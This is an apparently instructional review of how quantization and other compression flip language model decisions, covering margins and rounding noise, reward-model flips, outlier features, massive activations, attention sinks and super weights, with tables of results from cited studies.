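Before rounding, Llama2-13b chat answers 535 of every 1,000 questions right and 465 wrong. Rounding makes about 33 of the right answers wrong. It also changes about 67 of the wrong answers, and the accuracy change and flip rate imply that about 32 of those become right, so accuracy barely changes.

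Nearly half of the changed wrong answers became correct, whereas random choice among the other three options would make a third correct. The same calculation gives between 47% and 58% for all five models. These odds are substantially better than random, though Dutta and colleagues describe them as slightly better. This is probably because a model that picks the wrong option often ranks the right one second, and a small disturbance moves the second choice into first place.

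*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. It found that quantized agents mostly made the same mistakes as the full-precision model, but more often. The two sets of failures had a correlation of 0.97, and only 0.18% were new.

Nothing guarantees the balance. Losses and gains are

losses = right answers × share that changes

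gains = wrong answers × share that changes × share of those that land on the correct option

A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers that compression can correct. Yi-34b chat gets 749 of 1,000 questions right, so its compressed copy loses about 44 correct answers and gains only about 27, even though wrong answers change three times as often as right ones. Level accuracy is therefore most likely on benchmarks that are fairly hard for the model, where many answers are wrong and many margins are small.

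### Rounding as noise on the margin

Several papers in 2026 turned this explanation into a formula. Let m be the margin in the full-precision model. Rounding adds an error to it, and the formula assumes that the error follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centered on zero with standard deviation σ. The answer flips when the error is large enough to push the margin past zero, which happens with probability

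P(flip) = Φ(−|m| ÷ σ)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. The bell curve is a natural first guess because the error in the margin is the sum of a great many small rounding errors. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Margin | Margin in noise units (m ÷ σ) | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16% |
| 1.0 | 2 | 2.3% |
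| 1.5 | 3 | 0.1% |

The flip rate on a benchmark is the average of these chances over its questions. It can rise because the rounding is coarser, which raises σ, or because more of the questions are close calls. Khan and Tiwari (2026) show the effect of the questions in *Sirius-Tiamat*, where they compressed Laya, a model with 421 million weights that reads a text and a question and picks one of several named options. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on items like those in its training data, but 21.4% on public benchmark questions, which were in a format absent from its training data and on which it scored near chance.

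### Testing the formula on reward models

The most thorough test of the formula used reward models, which score a chat model's replies so that developers can train it or pick its best reply. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, ran eight reward models and their 4-bit copies on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of replies in which one reply is known to be better. The margin is the difference between the two scores, and a flip is a pair on which the copy and the original prefer different replies. One copy, of a model with about a billion weights, had 119 flips. Sixty preferences became wrong and 59 became right, so accuracy went from 88.41% to 88.38%.

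Shewale and colleagues measured σ directly, as the standard deviation of the difference between the copy's margins and the original's, rather than fitting it to the flips. In 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had margins of less than two noise units. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of all comparisons had margins that small. For one copy of the largest model, which has eight billion weights, only 7% of the comparisons did, and they included all of the flips. For one copy of the smallest, with 0.6 billion, 64% of the comparisons did, and they included 96% of the flips, which is a much weaker result.

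Model size mattered for the same reason. Within one family of models, σ fell from 34% of the spread of the margins at 0.6 billion weights to 10% at 8 billion. In larger models, the gap between good and bad replies is larger relative to the rounding noise, and the flip rate under the same 4-bit format fell from 6.8% to 1.2%.

The formula predicts the total number of flips less accurately. Shewale and colleagues estimated σ on half of the pairs and predicted the flips on the other half. The predicted flip rate was too high in all 30 settings. For the billion-weight model, it was 7.3%, while the observed rate was 3.8%. Most of the excess came from right decisions turning wrong, which the formula overestimated by a factor of 1.1 to 2.4. Shewale and colleagues do not explain the overestimate.

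Shewale and colleagues also tested three language models acting as judges, which compare two replies and answer "A" or "B". The predicted flip rate was again too high in four of the six settings, but too low in the other two, once by a wide margin. For a plainly rounded copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the formula predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Many of those flips had margins of three to five noise units, where almost none would occur if the noise followed a bell curve. A judge whose answers were unrelated to the original's would disagree on about half the pairs, so this copy had lost much of the original's judgment.

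The margin predicted well which decisions would flip. A randomly chosen flipped comparison had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one 93% of the time. The bell curve adds nothing to this ranking, because dividing every margin by the same σ doesn't change their order. On familiar material, an estimate that applied the flip rate from 200 sample problems to the rest was off by 0.99 points on average, while the formula was off by 2.35. When Shewale and colleagues moved from RewardBench to a set of math problems with deliberately persuasive wrong answers, the formula was off by only 0.59 points. The counted rate was off by 3.40 because the new set had a different mix of margins.

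### Do margins shrink instead?

According to Khan and Tiwari, *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026) proposes instead that quantization shrinks all decision margins by roughly the same proportion. For example, a quantized copy might keep 60% of every margin.

Shrinking alone can't flip anything. A margin of 0.2 that shrinks to 0.12 still favors the same option. Shrinking matters because it brings answers within reach of whatever noise remains. With σ = 0.5, a margin of 1.0 flips 2.3% of the time, but if it first shrinks to 0.6, it flips 11.5% of the time. A general version of the formula therefore has three parts:

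new margin = c × old margin + b + noise

Here c is the shrinkage factor and b is a constant shift. Pure noise means c = 1 and b = 0.

Shewale and colleagues fitted this three-part version to half of their comparisons and tested it on the rest. Plain 4-bit rounding shrank the smallest model's margins to about 62% of their original size, but the better quantization methods left margins almost unchanged in most models. Accounting for this shrinkage hardly helped to predict flips. The three-part version beat pure noise in only 17 of the 30 settings. For the smallest model with plain rounding, 171 right decisions turned wrong in the test half, while pure noise predicted 216 and the three-part version predicted 268.

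Khan and Tiwari tested the idea on Laya and got a third result, in which margins fell by a constant amount instead of shrinking in proportion. A line fitted to the margins predicted the flip rate on new items to within 1.1 points when they rounded the weights, but was off by up to nine points when they removed layers or other parts of the model.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open language models with 802 altered copies, including some that were rounded or pruned, some with layers deleted, and some with random noise added to the weights. Felicio counts a flip wherever the model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) changes. At positions with small margins, where the top two tokens were nearly tied, compression moved the margin toward a flip 50.4% of the time and away from one the rest of the time.

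An even split fits the noise account and is evidence against a constant downward shift, which would have pushed most small margins toward a flip. It is weaker evidence against proportional shrinkage, because 60% of a margin near zero is still near zero. The noise and shrinkage accounts may both be partly right, with shrinkage mostly lowering the model's confidence in answers that were far from flipping and noise determining which close answers flip. Laya is also much smaller than the models Felicio tested and built differently, so it may respond differently to rounding.

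### From divergence to flips

Developers often report how far a copy has drifted from its original as a distance between their probabilities for the next word. Felicio found that one such distance, total variation, was almost equal to the flip rate when averaged over a text. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the original gives three words probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 and the copy gives them 0.46, 0.50 and 0.04, the total variation is (0.04 + 0.05 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.05. Across the copies, the median ratio of flip rate to average total variation was 1.05, and 95% had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. A copy with an average total variation of 0.05 therefore changes about 5% of next-word choices.

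The more common measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is harder to interpret. A small disturbance moves the margin in proportion to its size but raises KL divergence in proportion to the square of its size. Doubling the disturbance roughly doubles the flips and quadruples the divergence, so a copy with a quarter of another's KL divergence still has about half as many flips. The conversion from KL divergence to flips also varies fourfold between models and texts. When Felicio compared copies of different models on different texts, the copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 11% of cases and the lower total variation in 1%.

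These relationships held for nearly every method of altering the model. Random noise in the weights and careful 4-bit quantization gave about the same number of flips at the same divergence, and only layer removal clearly differed. This is good evidence that the number of flips depends mainly on the size of the disturbance, but it doesn't show that flips from different methods have the same consequences.

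### Flips that compression did not cause

Some differences between a compressed model and its original have causes other than compression. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that switching models between two 16-bit number formats was enough to change some of the words they chose. In one model, the average gap in score between the top two words was 0.015 at the steps where the choice changed and 3.93 at the others.

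Software settings can have the same effect. Servers often store intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when the same text recurs. Reuse would change nothing in exact arithmetic, but computers round every intermediate sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured this in multi-step tool tasks with Qwen2.5-7B. Without reuse, repeated runs matched word for word. With reuse, 37.4% of tasks took a different course at 16 bits and 82.5% did at 4 bits. Between 16 and 3 bits, close calls became only about 1.2 times as common, but the disturbance to the margins (σ in the noise formula) grew 4.9-fold. Most of the increase came from the routines that compute with 4-bit weights, since running the same rounded weights through the 16-bit routines produced about as much divergence as the 16-bit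 model.

Restarting a server or reordering its requests can also flip answers. *Exact on Paper* (2026) found that small margins predict these flips and flips from speed-ups that should leave the output unchanged equally well. They predict flips from 8-bit weights somewhat less well, because 8-bit weights also flip answers with moderate margins. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), light edits to the wording of French questions also turned right answers wrong, mostly in the quarter of questions with the smallest margins, in all six models tested.

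The baseline for any flip count should include answers that change because of details such as batch size and item order, though such flips are not always common. When Khan and Tiwari reran the uncompressed Laya with other batch sizes and a different item order, none of its 2,294 decisions changed.

Answers can also change when a model's two leading words are exactly tied. Models that compute in 16 bits round their scores coarsely, so the top two words can have identical scores. Felicio found such ties at a median of 1.16% of steps, and any disturbance can break them.

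The share of changed answers also depends on whether it includes changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them raises the MMLU figure for the 4-bit Llama2-13b copy from 6.49% to 10.01%. Dutta and colleagues exclude these changes from their definition of a flip, but some of their figures include them. Their range of 8 to 16% for one 4-bit scheme on MMLU matches their table that includes these changes, while the range in their table of flips as they define them is 5.7 to 10.9%.

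When models write out their answers, some of the counted changes may only be changes in formatting. For example, a scoring program might look for a number after the words "The answer is", while the compressed copy puts the same number in bold at the end without those words. The program would then record a loss although the answer is the same. Counting refusals by searching for set phrases could cause the same error. Shewale and colleagues guarded against this by checking that their judges produced an "A" or a "B", which the judges did on at least 98% of 200 sample prompts.

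A flip can also be real but make little difference. Shewale and colleagues had a reward model and its 4-bit copy each choose the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 math problems. They chose different solutions for 50.3% of the problems, but the final answers differed on only 4.5%. In almost a third of the cases where the choices differed, at least one of the models had a tie for the top score.

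Dutta and colleagues argue that flips signal worse quality in open-ended conversation. They had GPT-4 grade replies on a scale of ten, and all six quantized copies of Llama2-70b chat scored below the original's 7.43, at 6.80 to 7.23. However, the grades are too noisy to be strong evidence for this. The copy that scored 7.23 had flipped only 0.26% of its MMLU answers, and two copies of the 13b model scored about 0.3 points higher than their original.

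### Which answers are at risk, and what the margin misses

The answers most likely to change are those on which the full-precision model was nearly undecided. In Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, the smaller of two decision models gave its top choice a probability below 0.7 on 16% of the questions. Those questions accounted for 98 to 100% of the changed answers, or flips, in its 8-bit copies and 86 to 90% in its 4-bit copies. Tran and colleagues' bound on each group's loss also depends on closeness to the decision boundary. Separate copies of a model tend to flip on the same inputs because they share its near-ties. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, two conversion tools with similar underlying routines shared flips on a ResNet-50 classifier about 32 times as often as chance would predict.

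Compression changes confident answers less often, but it does change some. In the same decision model, one 4-bit copy changed 11 of the 18,125 answers that the original gave with at least 90% confidence. The corresponding copy of a larger model changed 28 of 19,233. Someone who double-checks only the uncertain answers will miss these changes. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* found that the margin was useful for locating changed answers only in copies that kept their accuracy, and that a conversion that did serious damage changed most answers, including confident ones.

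The size of the margin also doesn't show whether flips will do harm on balance. Shewale and colleagues gave reward models a choice between one correct solution and three persuasive wrong ones. The same 4-bit format made one family of models easier to fool, with 73 harmful flips and 35 helpful ones, and another family harder to fool, with 13 harmful and 41 helpful.

Flips also cancel out in measures of social bias. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models on 13 sets of bias questions and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall bias score. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

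The noise formula also assumes that rounding disturbs every input equally, which is probably its weakest assumption. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared various 3-bit and 4-bit methods on the same passages of web text. The errors from different methods had an average correlation of 0.82, so some passages are hard to process at low precision whichever method is used. Two answers with the same margin can therefore have different risks of changing. Part of the difference is visible before any rounding, in the size of the numbers in the full-precision model's residual stream, the running list of values that each layer reads and adds to. Chang and colleagues propose that this size affects how much rounding errors grow and accumulate through the network.

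## Outlier features and the few weights that language models depend on

Chang and colleagues' proposal is about how rounding errors grow as they pass through a network. Large numbers also make the rounding coarser, because the largest number in a group sets the step size for the whole group. The five weights in the earlier example had a 4-bit step size of 0.1. Adding a weight of 7.0 raises it to 7.0 ÷ 7 = 1.0.

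| Original weight | Quantized with step size 0.1 | Quantized with step size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.12 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 7.0 | (not in the group) | 7 |

The large weight is still represented accurately. Four of its neighbors become zero, and 0.70 becomes 1, an error six times the largest possible before. Each extra bit roughly halves the step size, so a value ten times larger than its neighbors reduces their precision by a little over three bits.

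Clipping the large weight from 7.0 to 0.7 restores the old step size but removes nine-tenths of that weight's value. With smaller groups, the large weight affects the rounding of fewer other weights, but more step sizes have to be stored. A program can also store the large weight separately in 16 bits, or apply a rotation that spreads its size over many numbers without changing what the network computes. An attacker can add large weights on purpose to increase the step size for the other weights in their groups.

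Clipping would be enough if networks could do without their largest values, but language models often can't.

### Outlier features in larger models

The same problem arises when a quantization method rounds activations as well as weights. Between layers, a transformer's activations form a table with one row for each token and one column for each hidden dimension, often thousands of columns in all. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that a few of these columns hold values up to 20 times larger than the others. They call a column an outlier feature if it has values of at least 6 in magnitude in at least a quarter of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. They chose 6 because quantization no longer worsened perplexity once they handled all values that large separately. They set the other two thresholds so that their smallest model, with 125 million weights,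 had exactly one outlier feature.

Outlier features became more common in larger models. Among ten models with up to 13 billion weights, the one with six billion had them in 65% of its layers and at 35% of token positions, while the one with 6.7 billion had them in every layer and at 75% of positions. This increase may be less sudden than the "phase shift" that Dettmers and colleagues describe, since the two models came from different developers, EleutherAI and Meta. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the outliers against how well each model predicts text, instead of against model size, the increase was smooth.

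For a passage of 2,048 tokens, the 6.7-billion-weight model produced about 150,000 outlier values, concentrated in six hidden dimensions. To test whether models need such dimensions, Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero. Perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%, which would raise a perplexity of 13 to between 91 and 143. Setting seven random dimensions to zero raised perplexity by about 0.1%.

The random dimensions held ordinary values, so zeroing them also changed the numbers much less than zeroing the outliers did. The control shows that the outlier dimensions matter, but not whether the model depends on their exact values or only on their being large.

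Giving each token its own step size doesn't solve the problem, because the large values are in the same columns for most tokens, so most rows contain one. LLM.int8() instead splits the calculation by column, using 16 bits for columns with any value above 6 and 8 bits for the other 99.9%. Each output of a layer is a sum, over the hidden dimensions, of activations times weights, so a computer can calculate the two parts separately and add them. The model still needs only about half the memory it does at 16 bits. The table shows perplexity on web text.

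| Weights in the model | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32 bits | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8 bits, one step size per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8 bits, a step size for each row and column | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

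Without the split, the 13-billion-weight model predicts text worse than rounded models a fifth of its size. In a separate test on OPT models with up to 175 billion weights, ordinary 8-bit copies of the largest models did no better than guessing. This kind of damage is obvious on a benchmark. GPTQ copies with 8-bit weights avoid it because their activations are not rounded.

Splitting off the outlier features keeps their large values accurate and gives all the other values a finer step size. Dettmers and colleagues write that even tiny errors in outlier features greatly affect performance, but they tested removing those features completely, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the finer step size.

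### Attention heads that do nothing

Outliers arise partly from attention, the step in which a transformer moves information between tokens. An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. It scores every pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query by the other's key. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the head outputs the average of the values, weighted by those shares.

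Because the shares always add up to 1, a head can't simply output zero when it has nothing useful to contribute. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) found that some heads in the language model BERT instead give almost all of their attention to uninformative tokens, such as periods, commas and separator marks, whose value lists are close to zero. More than 97% of the outliers recorded in BERT's last layers were at such tokens. Image models showed a similar pattern with uninformative image patches, for example in the background.

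This workaround requires large numbers. Suppose 100 tokens have the same score and an uninformative token scores higher by a gap g. The 100 tokens then get a combined share of

100 ÷ (100 + e^g)

This is 40% for a gap of 5, 0.5% for a gap of 10 and 0.003% for a gap of 15. It never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap. The model also rescales each token's numbers between layers, so an earlier layer has to produce a very large value to keep the gap wide.

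Bondarenko and colleagues tested this by training BERT from scratch with a softmax that can output exact zeros. It replaces each attention share s with 1.03 × s − 0.03 and sets negative results to zero, which removes every share below about 2.9%. The largest activation was 20, compared with 735 in ordinary BERT. Before rounding, the two models had about the same perplexity (4.41 for the modified model and 4.49 for ordinary BERT). After weights and activations were rounded to 8 bits, the modified model's perplexity was 4.55 and ordinary BERT's was 1,294.

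A weaker version, with 0.003 in place of 0.03, left the largest activation at 688, probably because the training passages had at most 128 tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each one about 0.8%. The stronger version sets all of those shares to zero, so a head can have no effect without producing any large number. The weaker version removes only shares below 0.3%, so a head still needs the gap to have no effect.

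### Massive activations and attention sinks

Some activations are far larger than those in an ordinary outlier feature. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined LLaMA2-7B on short sentences. One hidden state had about 40,000 values with a median magnitude of 0.2, and four of them were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. These massive activations always appear in the same two hidden dimensions, at the first token and at the first period or line break.

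An outlier feature is a dimension with large values for many tokens, while a massive activation is a single large value at one token. Using Dettmers and colleagues' definition, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of them in a dimension that held massive activations.

The difference matters for rounding. Rounding the whole hidden state to 8 bits with one step size would make the step about 21 (2,622 ÷ 127), and all but roughly 100 of the 40,000 values would become zero. Using a separate step size for each token confines this damage to the one or two tokens with massive activations, but it doesn't help much with outlier features, which affect most tokens.

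Zeroing the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B where they first appear made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. But when Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them with their averages over 100 passages, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. The model needs these activations, but they work like built-in constants and carry almost no information about the particular input.

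The largest massive activation varied by about 141 around an average of 2,557, and removing this variation did no harm. An 8-bit rounding error of at most 10 would therefore probably be harmless too. The danger is that rounding can damage the numbers next to the massive activations.

The tokens with massive activations also attract most of the attention in later layers. Researchers call a token an attention sink if it receives a great deal of attention regardless of its content. Work from 2026 separates massive activations from attention sinks, which for some time appeared to be parts of the same mechanism.

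*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through several model families. One or two early blocks add the huge values, later layers carry them along, and a block near the end cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. Almost any token produces them if it comes first in the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention step is the same calculation every time.

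Most current models rescale each token's numbers to a standard overall size before every block. When two of a token's numbers are enormous, the rescaling shrinks the rest to almost nothing, so all tokens with massive activations reach the attention heads as nearly identical lists of numbers. This gives the heads a fixed target for unneeded attention.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether one phenomenon requires the other by training models with seven billion weights from scratch and changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

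| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra rescaling after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function in place of rescaling | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A learned gate that can switch off each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training only on predictions after the first 1,024 tokens | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

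The extra rescaling and the bounded function each removed most of the massive activations and left the sinks in place. The last change did the reverse. Neither phenomenon is necessary for the other, and a model can do without either one without an increase in perplexity. The gate result also supports Bondarenko and colleagues' explanation in a much larger model, since heads that can switch themselves off have little need for a sink.

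*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that attention sinks and massive activations each prevent a different kind of excessive mixing between tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces massive activations to one layer in each model.

A network can be trained to work without massive activations, but this doesn't make existing models safer to prune or quantize. LLaMA2-7B breaks down when its massive activations are removed.

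### Super weights

Massive activations have a source in the weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, reported that removing just one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights leaves the model unable to write sensible text. This weight, which they call a super weight, is in the third layer, in the matrix that produces the output of the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

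They found the super weight by looking for spikes in activations. If the input to this matrix has one unusually large number and the output has another, the weight that connects them is the candidate. The search takes one pass through the model with any prompt. The super weights in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B feed hidden dimensions 2533 and 4743 respectively, where Sun, Chen and colleagues had already found massive activations by a different method. Removing Llama-7B's super weight shrinks its massive activation by 75%.

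The table compares this removal with the removal of the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1 | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| 7,000 largest other weights removed | 69.2 | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed, massive activation restored | 50.1 | 721 |

Without the super weight, the model gives far more probability to common function words and punctuation. "The" becomes about twice as likely and a comma about ten times as likely. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9%.

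Yu and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that restoring the massive activation recovers about 42% of the lost quality, so the super weight must also act in some other way. Two of the seven scores behind that row look like copying mistakes, because the HellaSwag and Winogrande scores match the original model's to the second decimal place. The recovery on the other five tasks is about 31%, so the true share is probably lower than 42%, but their conclusion still holds.

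Ordinary compression is unlikely to delete a super weight. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights first, and rounding to the nearest level changes a large weight only slightly in proportion to its size. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors of up to three and found that some increases slightly improved accuracy, so a small error in a super weight should have little effect. AWQ adds protection by multiplying Llama-7B's super weight by 12 before rounding.

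The problem for compression is again the step size. When Yu and colleagues rounded Llama-7B's weights and activations to 8 bits, perplexity rose from 5.68 to 5.83. Keeping only the massive activations out of the rounding brought it down to 5.74, but doing the same in Mistral-7B changed perplexity by only 0.01. SmoothQuant, which rescales every activation channel, brought Llama-7B's perplexity to 5.71.

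Mixture-of-experts models have a similar dependence at a larger scale. They send each token through a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these experts are pivotal to the model's computation.

### Does every model have super weights?

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, July 2026) repeated the removal experiment on ten models. It used the positions that Yu and colleagues had identified from activation spikes for five of the models, and the two weights with the largest magnitude for the other five. ARC-Easy is a set of four-option science questions.

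| Model | How they chose the weights | Number removed | Perplexity before → after | ARC-Easy accuracy before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Activation spikes | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | Activation spikes | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | Activation spikes | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Activation spikes | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 |
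| Llama-3-8B | Activation spikes | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Largest magnitude | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3 → 82.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Largest magnitude | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5 → 74.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Largest magnitude | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3 → 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | Largest magnitude | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8 → 76.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | Largest magnitude | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9 → 85.8 |

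Subramanian and colleagues write in their summary that the damage "does not universally apply to all LLMs", but their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The original result replicated in every model where they used the original method. For the removals that did no harm, they used a different method, which Yu and colleagues had already shown to miss the super weight, since removing the 7,000 largest other weights hardly affected Llama-7B. The largest weight in the Qwen model has a magnitude of 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so size alone doesn't identify the weights that matter, as Subramanian and colleagues also conclude.

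It is therefore still unclear whether these Qwen and Gemma models have super weights. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early feed-forward blocks produce massive activations in larger Qwen2.5 models, but a block can produce a large value without relying on a single weight.

After the removal, OLMo-7B could barely predict text, with a perplexity above 42,000, yet it still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly. The scoring program compares four fixed answers and picks the one to which the model gives the highest probability. The ranking of those answers can stay the same even when all four probabilities are badly wrong, so a multiple-choice benchmark can understate even a general collapse in performance.

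### Understanding a text and recalling a fact

If one ability depended on a few large values, coarse rounding might damage that ability and leave the rest intact. The most direct evidence for this comes from *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025), which studies large values in the queries and keys of attention heads. These are distinct from the massive activations in the hidden state, and they cluster at similar positions in different heads. They appear in models that encode word order by rotating queries and keys, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but not in GPT-2 or OPT, which encode it in other ways.

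Jin and colleagues replaced the largest number in each query and key with the average while the model read the prompt, but not while it wrote its answer. They compared tasks that depend on text in the prompt with questions about facts the model had learned in training. In the passkey task, the model has to find a short code hidden in meaningless text. In IMDB, it has to judge whether a film review is positive or negative. The table shows accuracy before and after the change.

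| Task | Gemma2-9B (%) | Llama3-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| Passkey, shortest version | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 9 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Facts about cities | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Facts about sports | 91.0 → 73.5 | 95.0 → 74.5 | 95.0 → 74.0 |
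| Facts about art | 84.0 → 68.0 | 93.5 → 64.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |

Replacing small values in the same way changed no score by more than three points. Jin and colleagues conclude that the large values help models understand supplied text but matter little for recall.

The contrast is real, but "little" understates the loss, since accuracy on the five sets of fact questions fell by 9 to 30 points. The questions about cities have only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of them right. Gemma2-9B lost almost half of its advantage over guessing on those questions.

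The models scored between 2% and 11% on the film reviews, which means that they mostly stopped giving usable answers. A model that no longer understood the reviews but still answered "positive" or "negative" would be right about half the time. Llama3-8B's perplexity on this task rose to about 80, and its output became highly repetitive. Some of what looks like lost understanding is therefore probably a loss of the ability to write coherent text. Some tasks are also harder than others. A math problem needs a long correct solution and a passkey needs every character right, whereas a question about a city needs one word. Even uniform damage would lower scores more on the harder tasks.

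Jin and colleagues also tested models on simple questions that followed a false statement. For example, they stated that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. The original Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B got about 50% of such questions right, and both did clearly better after the large values were replaced. A general breakdown would not improve any score, but a model that lost access to the misleading text and kept its stored facts would do better on this test. This is good evidence that part of the damage is selective.

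The evidence that quantization causes the same selective damage is much weaker. Jin and colleagues compressed Llama3-8B with three methods. The model kept its performance on all tasks with AWQ and SmoothQuant. With GPTQ, which does nothing special for large values, it kept its performance on fact questions but only about 75% of its original accuracy on two sets of math problems. They attribute the difference to the protection of large values in AWQ and SmoothQuant.

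But the methods differ in many other ways. SmoothQuant, for example, also rounds activations. The pattern of losses doesn't fit well either. Replacing the large values directly hurt the passkey task and the film reviews as badly as the math problems, whereas GPTQ did most of its damage on math. Dutta and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation. Written-out math solutions had many more flips than short factual answers because one changed word can alter everything after it, so ordinary rounding noise would produce the same ranking of tasks even if the large values were untouched. Separating the two explanations would require adding random noise of the same size as GPTQ's rounding error to the weights and checking whether the math scores fell by as much.

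## Networks that compute the same function but compress differently

Random noise in a network's weights changes its outputs, but some other changes to the weights don't. Two networks with different weights are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input. No test of their outputs, whether of accuracy, margins or refusals, can distinguish them, but rounding their weights can leave one nearly intact and reduce the other to guessing.

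### Rescaling a hidden unit

Many image classifiers use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a number by a positive factor s doesn't change its sign, so

ReLU(s × z) = s × ReLU(z)

Let z be the weighted sum of a hidden unit's inputs plus its bias, a learned constant. Through an outgoing weight v, the unit adds v × ReLU(z) to the next layer. If its incoming weights and bias are multiplied by s and its outgoing weights divided by s, it adds

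(v ÷ s) × ReLU(s × z) = (v ÷ s) × s × ReLU(z) = v × ReLU(z)

which is the same as before. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, set out this rule for ReLU networks of any depth. Every hidden unit can have its own factor, so each network belongs to an infinite family of equivalent ones.

Suppose a small network has two positive inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units that each read one of them. The incoming weights are 0.70 and 0.04 and the outgoing weights are 0.20 and 1.40, so the output is

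0.70 × 0.20 × x₁ + 0.04 × 1.40 × x₂ = 0.14x₁ + 0.056x₂

Rounding each layer to the levels from −7 to 7 gives the first layer a step size of 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1, so 0.04 becomes zero. Both outgoing weights are exact multiples of their step size, 0.2, so rounding doesn't change them. But the second unit now has no input, so the compressed copy ignores x₂.

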